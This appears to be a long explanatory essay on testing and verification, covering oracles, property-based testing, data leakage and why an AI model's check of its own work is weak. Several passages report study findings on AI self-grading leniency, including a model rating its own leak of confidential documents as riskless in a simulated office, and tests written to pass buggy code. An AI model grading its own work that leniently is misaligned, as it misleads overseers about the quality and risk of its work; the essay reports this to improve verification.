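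Mayo also explains why a high ratio can mislead. Suppose someone compares the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white with the hypothesis that all swans are black. A single white swan rules out the second, so the ratio is infinite, but it does very little to show that the true figure is 90% rather than 30%. The date check has the same limitation because it compares correct programs with one kind of faulty program. A pass is strong evidence that the program doesn't sort dates as text, but hardly any evidence that it can handle an invoice without a date.

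She would not judge the test by the last column of the table, however, because severity in her sense measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. The distinction makes little practical difference when choosing between checks for a single failure, since both approaches favour the check that a faulty program would be less likely to pass.

### The oracle problem

Dates are easy to check because everyone knows the calendar. A program that forecasts next year's milk sales is harder to check because nobody knows the right answer yet. Software researchers call the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys attempts to solve it and quotes an early description of the hardest cases as programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place."

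One way round the problem is to test the program on cases with known answers. The firm could give the forecasting program its sales up to 2024 and compare the forecast for 2025 with its actual sales. However, the known cases may be too few or too easy. *Teralizer* (2025) describes a function that should return a number's absolute value, meaning its size without the sign. If a fault makes the function return −5 for 5, a test that uses only 0 still passes.

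Another is to check properties that every right answer has. In *property-based testing*, the tester writes such a property and a program checks it on many generated inputs. For the invoice program, the property could be that the output is in date order and contains each invoice as many times as the input does. Hypothesis, a widely used Python library for this, tries 100 inputs by default. When one fails, it searches for a smaller input that also fails, so the tester might see two identical invoices instead of a list of forty.

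The generator needs as much thought as the property. If it draws customers, dates and amounts from wide ranges, it will almost never produce the same invoice twice, and a program that drops duplicates will pass. The tester has to make the generator repeat invoices.

*Metamorphic testing* compares the program's answers to related inputs, so it can work even when nobody knows the correct answer to any of them. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes eˣ. Since eᵃ × e⁻ᵃ = 1, its results for 0.3 and −0.3 should multiply to 1, apart from rounding. A program that computes 2ˣ by mistake also passes this test, as does one that always returns 1. Also checking one known answer, e¹ ≈ 2.718, catches both.

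The relations needn't be numerical. Researchers have tested search engines on the principle that a search for pages matching either of two queries should find at least as many pages as a search for one query alone. The engine fails if the broader search returns fewer results, and the tester doesn't have to know which pages it should have found.

To check a claim in a report, it often helps to work out what else must be true if the claim is. If an AI model writes that 63% of 50 customers preferred a new label, some whole number of customers must come to 63%. But 31 customers would be 62% and 32 would be 64%, so either the claim is wrong or some customers didn't answer. Similarly, if a citation is right, the cited paper must exist and support the claim. MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a chapter of a guide for researchers, recommends looking up the 20 to 30 percent of citations that the main argument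 depends on and spot-checking the rest. It also warns that AI summaries of real papers often make the evidence seem more conclusive than it is, so the check should compare the claim with the paper's findings.

An independently written second program can also serve as an oracle. So can a certificate, which is extra output that makes a solution easy to confirm. If none of these is available, a person has to judge the result.

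### AI agents that write the properties

Thinking of good properties takes time and knowledge of the software. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave the job to an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The agent read a Python module's code and documentation to find properties the code was supposed to have, then wrote and ran tests for them. When a test failed, the agent decided whether it had found a real bug or needed to correct the test. It went through 933 modules from 100 packages and produced 984 bug reports.

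Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of these reports. They judged 56% to be valid bugs, and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the software's maintainers. Because the sample is small, the 56% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. It is also likely too high for the full set, because the sample came from the 80% of reports that an AI model had scored highest. The researchers estimate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug. If none of the lowest-scoring fifth were valid, the cost would be about $12, which is still cheap compared with a programmer's time.

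Some of the properties were very simple. Random values drawn from a Wald distribution can't be negative, but NumPy, Python's main numerical library, sometimes returned negative numbers. Splitting a dictionary (a table of names and values) into chunks and rejoining them should restore the original, but a function in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service kept returning the first chunk. The maintainers of both packages accepted fixes.

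Another property that looked just as safe led to a false alarm. The agent assumed that a function for the date of Easter should always return a Sunday, and found years in which it didn't. The maintainers explained that this was intended, because the function can use the older Julian calendar, though they agreed that it was confusing. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes oracles as useful tools that sometimes lead to the wrong decision, as the Easter rule did here. The two reviewers also often disagreed about which reports were valid until they discussed them.

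In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten programs, including the PostgreSQL database and the GCC compiler. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the other 136, fixed 23 and rejected three, and have not yet responded to the rest.

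The agent's tests can raise many false alarms, despite the low number of rejections. In one run the tests produced 627 distinct failures, and only nine of the 30 that the researchers sampled were real faults. The earlier 56% isn't directly comparable because it was for reports that the agent had already judged to be bugs. A test failure is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't yet prove that there is a bug.

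One of the real faults was in cronie, which runs scheduled jobs on Unix computers. According to its manual, `*/2` in the day-of-week field means every second day from Sunday, so the job should run on Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday. The agent wrote a 92-line program that worked out the correct times from the manual, then compared them with the times listed by one of cronie's own tools. When the period being listed started on a Sunday, the tool also included midnight on Monday. The program was useful here because it was based on the manual and not on cronie's code. In 78% of its tests, the agent took the property it was testing from documentation.

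### A worked case: the leaking classifier

Suppose a team wants a classifier, a program that assigns cases to groups, to tell from a blood sample whether a patient has a certain disease. The team has 10,000 measurements for each of 1,000 patients, half of them ill. It picks the 20 measurements that differ most between ill and healthy patients, sets aside 100 ill and 100 healthy patients as a test set, and trains the classifier on the other 800. The classifier gets 85% of the test patients right. (All these numbers are invented.)

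The suspected failure is *leakage*, meaning that the classifier has benefited from information about the test answers. The team used all 1,000 patients, including the test patients, to choose the 20 measurements. A measurement that made the top 20 by luck will tend to separate ill from healthy among the test patients too, because their results helped to select it.

The 85% accuracy doesn't show whether there is leakage, since an excellent classifier without leakage might also reach it. The team needs a test on which sound and leaking procedures would give different results. It can create one by shuffling the labels, which record who is ill, so that they are unrelated to the blood samples. There is then nothing to learn, so the team knows in advance that a sound procedure should get about 50% of the test patients right, while a leaking one will do better.

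The effect can be large even with 1,000 patients. The correlation between an irrelevant measurement and the shuffled labels then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√1000, or 0.03. The 20 most extreme of 10,000 measurements will be more than three standard deviations from zero, with correlations of about 0.1 or −0.1. Any one of them would classify about 54% of the test patients correctly. If the 20 are unrelated to one another, together they would classify roughly two thirds correctly, although none is related to the labels.

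The team then fixes the pass condition. If a sound classifier is only guessing on 200 patients, its accuracy has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. The team decides to pass the procedure if the accuracy is no higher than 57%, two standard deviations above chance. A sound procedure would exceed this only about 2% of the time. As a trial, the team writes two simple versions of the procedure, one that selects measurements before setting the test patients aside and one that selects them afterwards, and confirms that only the first fails.

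It then shuffles the labels, keeping both groups of patients half ill and half healthy, and reruns every step from selection on. The accuracy is 70%, more than five standard deviations above chance, so the procedure leaks.

The team must repeat the selection with the shuffled labels. If it kept the 20 measurements it had chosen with the real labels and only retrained the classifier, those measurements would have no connection with the shuffled labels. Accuracy would fall to about 50% whether or not the original procedure leaked, so the check would have a ratio of 1.

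Leakage of this kind can be extreme. *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification*, a paper on detecting ovarian cancer, cites an experiment in which leakage produced perfect classification of completely fake data. A slight leak is harder to detect. If it raised accuracy on shuffled labels to only 53%, a single run would exceed the 57% limit little more than a tenth of the time. Repeating the shuffle helps. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* used 20 shuffles of gene data to average out random variation. Averaging 20 runs here would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.8 points, and with a limit of 52% the team would detect the same leak about nine times in ten.

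The shuffled result doesn't show how accurate the classifier is. Subtracting 20 points from 85% would be wrong, because measurements related to the disease may fill places in the top 20 that chance matches filled in the shuffled run. To find the accuracy, the team has to choose the measurements again without the test patients. *Gene selection and classification of microarray data using random forest* did this by dividing its samples into ten parts, then ranking the genes on nine parts and testing on the one left out, for a total of ten rounds.

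Other kinds of leakage would pass this check. If one of the measurements were the dose of a drug that doctors prescribe only after diagnosis, the classifier could infer the diagnosis from it. Shuffling the labels would also break the link between dose and diagnosis, so accuracy would fall to 50%. The team would have to look for this failure separately, for instance by finding out when each measurement was taken.

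### How checks go wrong

A check can't expose an error if its oracle contains the same error. This happens most simply when someone runs the invoice program once and saves its output as the expected result. Later runs will match that output even though it is missing an invoice. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed 83 studies in which language models wrote or acted as oracles. In 17 of them, the oracle was derived mainly from the existing code or its tests. Such oracles can detect later changes in behaviour, but not existing bugs. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would cite to defend the verdict.

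The copying is often harder to see. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, Canedo (2026) examined the tests of his own air traffic control simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly a racetrack-shaped holding pattern, whose width depends on their speed. One test measured the width and required it to be within 6% of the expected value. When Canedo changed the simulator's speed table from 230 to 200 knots, the pattern shrank by 24%, but the test still passed. It calculated the expected width from the simulated aircraft's speed, so the fault changed both the expected and the measured width.

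Canedo then made the test take the speed from published aviation procedures, without changing the simulator. Out of 46 deliberately altered versions of the code, the tests now caught eight that they had previously missed. This is one system studied by its own author, so the numbers may not carry over to others. But the mistake is easy to make in any test that calculates its expected result with the code it is testing.

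Changing the pass condition after seeing the result also weakens a check. Suppose a leaking classifier averages 60% on shuffled labels. With the limit at 57%, it passes a single run about 20% of the time. If the team allows itself up to three shuffles and accepts any pass, the classifier passes about half the time, and the ratio falls from about 5 to about 2. Each run looks proper on its own, so the team has to calculate the ratio for the whole procedure it carried out. Mayo makes a related criticism of Bayes factors, a common measure of statistical evidence, because they don't account for how often a procedure would lead to a wrong conclusion. One could reply that the calculation should include the earlier runs, since they are evidence too, but that works only if the team has kept them.

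Writing the condition down in advance helps, though perhaps less than people hope. Rubin (2025) argues that if researchers may depart from their plan in response to the data, nobody knows how often the procedure would go wrong, so having a plan doesn't make it easier to judge how severe the test was. If the team discovers that its condition was mistaken, for example because the test set wasn't balanced and so chance wasn't 50%, it should write a corrected condition and apply it to a new shuffle, not to the result it has already seen.

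Some checks test something easier than the failure they are meant to catch. One of the agent's tests for PostgreSQL generated queries and discarded any that the database refused to run. This prevented false alarms from invalid queries, but Naziri and colleagues point out that the test could therefore never detect the database wrongly refusing a valid query.

Checks that are too weak may be more common than checks that are too strict. Of the studies Mughal and Bilal reviewed, 38 reported weak or missing assertions and 11 reported assertions that rejected correct behaviour. These figures count how many studies mentioned each problem, so they don't measure how often it occurs. They may understate the difference, because a check that is too strict soon draws attention with false alarms, while a weak one keeps passing and gives nobody a reason to look at it.

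Canedo's simulator had a weak check of this kind too. In one session, an aircraft flew a perfectly shaped holding pattern 8.5 nautical miles from the point it was supposed to circle. The holding-pattern tests had passed throughout because they checked the order in which the aircraft flew the legs, but not its location. Deliberately moving the pattern in a copy of the simulator would have exposed the gap, because all those tests would still have passed.

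## Why a system's check of its own work is not enough

The quickest way to check the invoice program is to ask the model that wrote it whether it works, or to have the same model write the tests. Many software teams already do something similar. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) examined the ten most active code-review bots and found that they often came from the same provider as the agent whose code they reviewed.

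A self-check can catch most errors in other people's work but miss most of the system's own, because whatever caused an error may also cause the check to miss it. In a made-up example, 10% of a system's programs are faulty, 6% because it misread the request and 4% because of slips such as a wrong variable name. If the self-check catches 90% of the slips but none of the misreadings, it misses 64% of the faulty programs (6.4% of all programs). Someone who had tested the check only on planted slips would have estimated a miss rate of 10%.

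### Errors that enter both the work and the check

Misreadings are the simplest case. The firm writes its dates with the day first, but suppose the model assumes the month comes first. Its program will then sort 01/02/2026 (1 February) before 03/01/2026 (3 January). If the model also writes the test, the test will be based on the same wrong order, and the program will pass.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes code and tests that agree with each other but not with the specification. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the first agent's misreading of the specification, for instance from the first agent's code or notes. Even an agent that has understood the task can leave cases untested because it never thought of them.

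*TDD-Agent* (2026) analysed the failures of an agent that writes tests alongside its code. In most of them, the finished program passed the agent's own tests but failed tests that the agent hadn't seen. Some of those programs may have failed because the agent's tests were incomplete, but the agent could not tell this from its own results.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how writing the code first affects the tests a model writes. They had five language models write ten solutions to each of a large set of Python problems, and for each problem kept the faulty solution that was hardest to expose. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written first. Writing the faulty code first therefore made the tests worse, but even the tests written first missed three quarters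 of the faults. Both detection rates would presumably be higher for ordinary faults, since the researchers left out the easy ones.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that when models wrote tests from buggy code, only 2.98% of the tests failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one. Many of the others were written as if the buggy behaviour were correct.

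Even a model that understands the request correctly may have learned something false, or something that has since changed. If a government changes its sales tax after the model's training ends, the model may write the old rate into the invoice program and use the same rate to calculate the expected total in its test.

One sign of such errors is that a model gives the same wrong answer repeatedly, even when each attempt starts afresh. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had models answer each problem eight times and calculated the chance that two wrong answers, picked at random, would be identical. For a problem with *n* wrong answers, of which *n*ₐ give the particular answer *a*, this is

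C = Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

For example, if five of the eight answers are wrong, and four of those are 12 and one is 15, C is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6.

Althoubi compared two sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning mode on and off. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the smaller model's average C was 0.38 without reasoning and 0.51 with it. C was higher with reasoning in all ten of his comparisons. A model that reasons makes fewer mistakes but repeats them more consistently. The 0.51 comes from only 25 problems, because the reasoning model rarely got a problem wrong twice, but the difference persisted when he compared the two modes on the same problems. The experiment can't show whether the repeated mistakes come from misreadings or false knowledge, but in either case a second attempt by the same model is a poor test of the first.

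### Leniency towards its own work

A model might also notice a flaw in its own work and still grade the work too generously. Researchers have reported for several years that language models prefer text they wrote themselves, so a model comparing its own summary with an equally flawed one would choose its own. Newer experiments suggest that much of this apparent preference came from how researchers measured it.

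Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed pool of 200, then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average marks, but some models made better selections, which nearly every judge rated highly. The researchers adjusted for this and for how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time. After these changes, the judges showed no overall preference for their own work.

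Labeling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its average score from about 4.5 to 4.9, regardless of which model had made it. The task has no right answers, so the effect may not carry over to judging whether a program works.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known experiments and attributed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, on average, to judges being unsure which answer was better, though some bias remained. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found self-preference in grading against set criteria, which was stronger when the judge recognised the text as its own. But in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), where three AI agents reviewed one another's papers, marks depended much more on which agent was reviewing than on self-preference. Every author received its lowest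 marks from the same agent and its highest from another. Self-preference looks like a minor problem for most self-checks.

Anchoring, the influence of an earlier answer on a later judgement, seems more serious. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software problems and rate whether the patches were correct, then checked them with the software's tests. When a patch appeared in a new conversation, a working patch had a 0.99 chance of being rated higher than a failing one. This chance fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one reply. The ratings of incorrect patches rose most.

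A system can also miss serious risks in its own actions. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leaking of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when it saw the action in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just taken the action itself. Giving a model more room to reason didn't consistently help. Telling a model that it had written a patch usually changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten, so knowing who the author was didn't cause the problem by itself. Chae and colleagues found a roughly similar, small label effect.

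Developers can easily overlook this bias. Khullar and colleagues found that one model's ratings of another model's patches were equally accurate in either position in the conversation. A developer who tested a self-check on such patches would therefore measure 0.99 and expect the same in use.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a similar gap in correcting errors. Models corrected a mistake when a user presented it, but often failed to correct the same mistake in their own output. The average "blind spot" across 14 open models was 64.5%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), and for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 it was 41.4%. Models can overcome this tendency, though. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), even models not specially trained to reason could recover from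 errors researchers inserted into their reasoning.

Training can add a motive for leniency. If developers reward a model whenever it grades its own answer as correct, the easiest way to earn the reward is to give every answer full marks. There seems to be little direct experimental evidence on this, but Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, show how a developer can avoid it. They were training a model to write mathematical proofs and to grade them. A separate verifier gave each proof a score *s* of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the model gave it a score *s′*. For an answer in the right format, the reward was

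R = 0.76 *s* + 0.24 (1 − |*s′* − *s*|) *q*

where *q* measures the quality of the model's written self-assessment. A model that submits a worthless proof and claims that it is perfect gets 0. If it admits that the proof is worthless, and explains why, it gets up to 0.24. Only a correct proof that the model also recognises as correct can earn the full 1. This works as long as *s* is accurate, so the problem moves to the verifier.

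### When self-checking works

In the best-known negative result, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems when asked to correct them without outside feedback. Some earlier successes had depended on telling the model whether its answer was right. Many newer models check and revise their work as part of their reasoning before they answer, and researchers now know more about which tasks benefit from such checks.

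One such task is finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. Finding them is hard, but checking a proposed solution only requires substituting the values. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave this task to five models and asked each to revisit its answers without outside help. On average, this removed about 66% of the errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 76% correct to 94%, and didn't change any correct answers to wrong ones.

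The same model did much worse on a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5%, but it abandoned more than three quarters of its originally correct answers. So few answers were correct at first that many of those were probably guesses, and the model had no easy way to identify which ones to keep.

Self-review of code also has mixed results. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review them without running any code. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 improved from 71.6% correct to 84.5%, repairing 21 of its 33 failed programs and breaking six that had worked. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at 91.4%, with three programs repaired and three broken. The researchers suggest that Opus had already done most of its checking while writing, since it spent more than twice as long on the first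 draft. They didn't compare the reviews with a second attempt from scratch, so part of GPT-5.5's gain may have come from trying again.

A self-check becomes much more useful when it brings in information from outside the model. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compared ways of correcting answers and found steadier gains from methods that consulted external sources. Running the code also provides outside information. If the invoice program crashes on an empty list, the crash is informative no matter who chose the list.

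Having a model run its own tests isn't enough if it also supplies the expected results. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied repairs to programs whose behaviour had changed after an update to Python, Node.js or SQLite. In the main experiments, the models wrote test inputs before making their repairs, and the researchers got the expected results by running the old program on the old version of the updated software. On the 21 tasks for which every model had written usable tests, a model's tests were no worse at catching its own faulty repairs than at catching those of other models. The comparison was exploratory, but the result makes sense, because a misreading could lead a model to choose a useless input but couldn't put a wrong expected result in the test.

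In another experiment, the models produced the expected results themselves. Nine wrong programs from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b passed the model's own tests. One additional input, which the researchers had written from the release notes, exposed eight of them.

Developers can also train a model to be a better verifier, as Shao and colleagues recently did in mathematics. When they asked their model to write and grade a proof in one reply, it tended to call the proof correct even if a separate verifier could easily find flaws. They had trained that verifier on mathematicians' scores of sample proofs. The verifier could still have earned full marks in training by giving the right score and inventing the reasons, so the mathematicians also graded its explanations, and the team used those grades to train a second verifier that checked whether the reported flaws were real.

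The resulting model, DeepSeekMath-V2, refined its proofs until it could find nothing wrong with them. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts graded these proofs, so the results are more convincing than some others in the paper that rely on the model's own verifier. Experts' scores had also trained the self-check, so it depended on outside information both in training and in confirming the results. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the experts' scores, but only after earlier rounds had produced a good verifier.

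The outside information can also come from software. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label the steps of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language, and trained verifiers on the labels. On four of five benchmarks, these verifiers did better than verifiers trained on a well-known set of human labels. All the faulty steps were Claude's mistakes, so the verifiers may be worse at spotting errors that Claude doesn't make. Learning to verify may even help a model solve problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to check their own solutions solved mathematics problems about as well as models trained to produce solutions.

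### Asking again, and other remedies

Asking the model to look again is the easiest remedy. It gives the model another chance to catch a slip, but the earlier answer and any misreading are still in the conversation. In the invented example, a second self-check of the same quality would reduce the share of faulty programs that pass from 6.4% to 6.04%, and no number of further checks would bring it below 6%.

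Repeating a review in the same session may add noise. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. A single review in the original session found 28% of the errors. A second review in the same session found 23%, and a larger share of its complaints were false. That difference could be due to chance. Adding the word "Wait" after a model's answer does seem to help with anchoring. *Spectral Origins* reports that it reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. But *Self-Correction Bench* concerns errors that the models have the knowledge to catch, so adding "Wait" may not help with a false belief or a misread request.

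Starting a new conversation deals with anchoring more directly, and it restored the ratings in the experiment by Khullar and colleagues to 0.99. In Song's study, however, a review in a fresh session was better than a second review in the old one but not reliably better than a single review there, and it still missed 73% of the errors. The study was small, and Song had to discard one set of results because he couldn't verify the records. The errors were also planted, so the model had no particular reason to share them. It might do worse at catching errors that come from its own misreadings and false beliefs, which a new conversation doesn't remove.

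Omitting the author's name and the original discussion also avoids most of the label effect. But the new conversation should include the firm's original request, and the model may misread it again. A misreading of it that happened by chance may disappear, but one the model makes nearly every time will recur. Using a different model for the review doesn't guarantee independence either, since different models can share errors.

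Prompting the model to approach the problem differently may not help. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave each attempt at competition mathematics its own strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, and found no improvement. Konstantinou and colleagues also found that asking for step-by-step reasoning made no apparent difference to the tests. A prompt that tells the model that the dates have the day first can correct the misreading, but only because a person knew about the failure and supplied the missing fact.

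The last common remedy is to ask for many answers and take the most frequent one. This works well against random slips, which rarely produce the same wrong answer. In Althoubi's experiments, going from one answer to eight removed about a quarter of the remaining errors on the 500 mathematics problems, whether or not the models used reasoning. Each answer starts from scratch, so earlier attempts don't influence later ones.

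Errors that the answers have in common remain. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts, *N* attempts are worth only

*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones, as *Model Capability Dominates* explains. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6, and even a thousand would count as no more than 3.3.

More votes can also make some answers worse. Suppose a model answering yes-or-no questions is right 90% of the time on four fifths of them and 20% of the time on the rest. A single answer is right 76% of the time. With enough votes, the majority is right on nearly all of the first group and wrong on nearly all of the second, so overall accuracy rises to about 80%. That gain hides a drop in accuracy on the second group from 20% to almost zero. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that when errors share a cause, the chance of a wrong majority approaches, as votes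 are added, the chance of meeting a case where each vote is more likely wrong than right.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that taking a majority vote over a model's repeated answers lowered small models' accuracy on most of a set of hard science problems. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote over three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4% on questions about videos, slightly below the 78.5% of a single run. On the questions it got wrong, Gemini had often misinterpreted the scene in the same way at least twice, for instance by counting one person in two shots as two people.

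Strong agreement among a model's answers doesn't show which ones to trust either. Althoubi cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed, though the records of that study were incomplete. Althoubi also tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, using eight models on five benchmarks, and none reliably beat a simple vote.

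### Filtering before other checks

A self-check can still save a lot of work as a first filter. In the Erdős project, Aletheia's verifier cut the number of answers people had to grade from 700 to 212. Most of the 212 were still flawed, which was acceptable for a filter but would not have been if the team had published them all.

Suppose the invoice firm's model writes 1,000 programs with the invented error rates from earlier, and the self-check also rejects 5% of the correct ones. It then rejects 36 faulty programs and 45 correct ones. Of the 919 that pass, 64 are faulty, and 60 of those are misreadings. The self-check has raised the share of misreadings among the faulty programs from 60% to 94%. The next check should therefore concentrate on whether the program does what the firm asked, using dates and expected results that came from the firm. It also has to cover every program that passed,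 including those the model was most confident about.

The filter also needs an occasional audit. If it rejects too many correct programs, or the model breaks them while trying to repair them, the filter may do more harm than good. Grading a random sample of the rejected programs would show how often this happens.

The model can't establish that it understood the request or that its knowledge is up to date by repeatedly passing its own work, because it would pass the same work if it were mistaken about either. A failure it reports can be much stronger evidence, because the firm can check it independently. If the model names two invoices that the program puts in the wrong order, the firm can run the program on them and look at a calendar.

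## Choosing an independent method of verification

A calendar is a good check on the order of two invoices because it has no connection to the model that wrote the sorting program. Many other checks are connected to the system they test. A second AI model has probably learned from much of the same text as the first, and the first model's developer would like to keep the firm as a customer. An *independent verifier* is a person, program or method whose errors are unrelated to the system's. There are several kinds of independence, and a verifier can easily have one and lack another.

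### What a verifier can be independent in

A verifier has independent *information* if its facts come from a source the system didn't use, such as the firm's paper invoices. It has an independent *method* if it reaches the result by another route, as when a bookkeeper compares totals instead of rereading the code. Independent *tools* matter because a fault in a shared tool can affect both a program and its test. If both use the same library to read dates, and the library swaps day and month, the test will pass despite the error. A verifier gets an independent *understanding of the task* by reading the firm's original request instead of the system's summary of it. It has no *interest in the outcome* if it gains nothing from a pass.

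Each kind protects against different errors. An auditor from another company has no reason to be lenient, but she may still approve a program that mixes up the day and month in dates if the model wrote the only specification she sees.

In the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, its standard for checking software, the engineering association IEEE (2005) defines three kinds of independence. *Technical* independence means that the checkers didn't help to develop the software and form their own understanding of the problem. They also use their own test tools, or first test any that they share with the developers. *Managerial* independence means that they belong to a separate organisation, decide what to test and how, and can report problems without the developers' approval. *Financial* independence means that the developers don't control their budget, and so can't end an awkward investigation by cutting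 its funds. The standard compares five common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | An organisation that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working alongside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
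| Internal | Other staff of the developer | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff, checking mainly that colleagues follow procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

IEEE (2025) has since replaced this text with a 2024 edition that also covers hardware. *SWE-141*, in NASA's software handbook, requires all three kinds of independence for the agency's most important projects, including human spaceflight and any project that costs more than $1 billion.

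Technical independence concerns the verifiers' tools and their understanding of the task, while managerial and financial independence concern their interest in the outcome. None of the three explicitly requires different information or a different method. A separate team with its own budget could still work from the same faulty document as the developers, reason the same way, and make the same mistake.

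### How often two checks miss the same error

Suppose two checks have miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ for some failure. The chance that both miss it is

P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. To derive this, let each check have a variable that equals 1 when it misses and 0 when it doesn't. The chance that both miss is the average of the product of these variables, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. The covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, and a variable that equals 1 with probability *m* has a standard deviation of √(*m*(1 − *m*)).

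With both miss rates at 0.2, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ. Uncorrelated checks let 4% of faults through, but checks with ρ = 0.5 let 12% through. At that correlation, the second check catches only 40% of the faults that got past the first, even though it catches 80% of faults overall. A second check that misses half of all faults would be more useful if its errors were uncorrelated with the first check's, because the two together would let only 10% through.

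Two checks can have correlated misses even when nothing was copied between them, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose half of the faults are easy, so both checks always catch them, and each check misses 40% of the hard ones. Each then misses 20% overall. Even if the checks miss hard faults independently, both miss 16% of those, or 8% of all faults. That is twice the 4% a tester would get by multiplying the two overall miss rates, and it corresponds to a correlation of ρ = 0.25.

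The correlation between what two checks miss can also be negative. If one check misses only lost invoices and another misses only dates in the wrong order, no fault gets past both. Choosing checks that cover each other's gaps can therefore work better than choosing two good checks whose misses are unrelated.

### Separate programs that fail together

In the late 1970s, software researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and a vote among their outputs decides each result. Its promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) rigorously tested this assumption.

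In one experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide whether radar reflections came from a threat that called for launching an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the versions on one million random inputs and compared their results with the output of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

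Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed.

Some of the shared faults were simple gaps in reasoning. Each program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

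The shared faults involved students from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing may have removed the faults peculiar to one program and left the shared ones. They used one fairly small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, and they concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts but might still be worthwhile.

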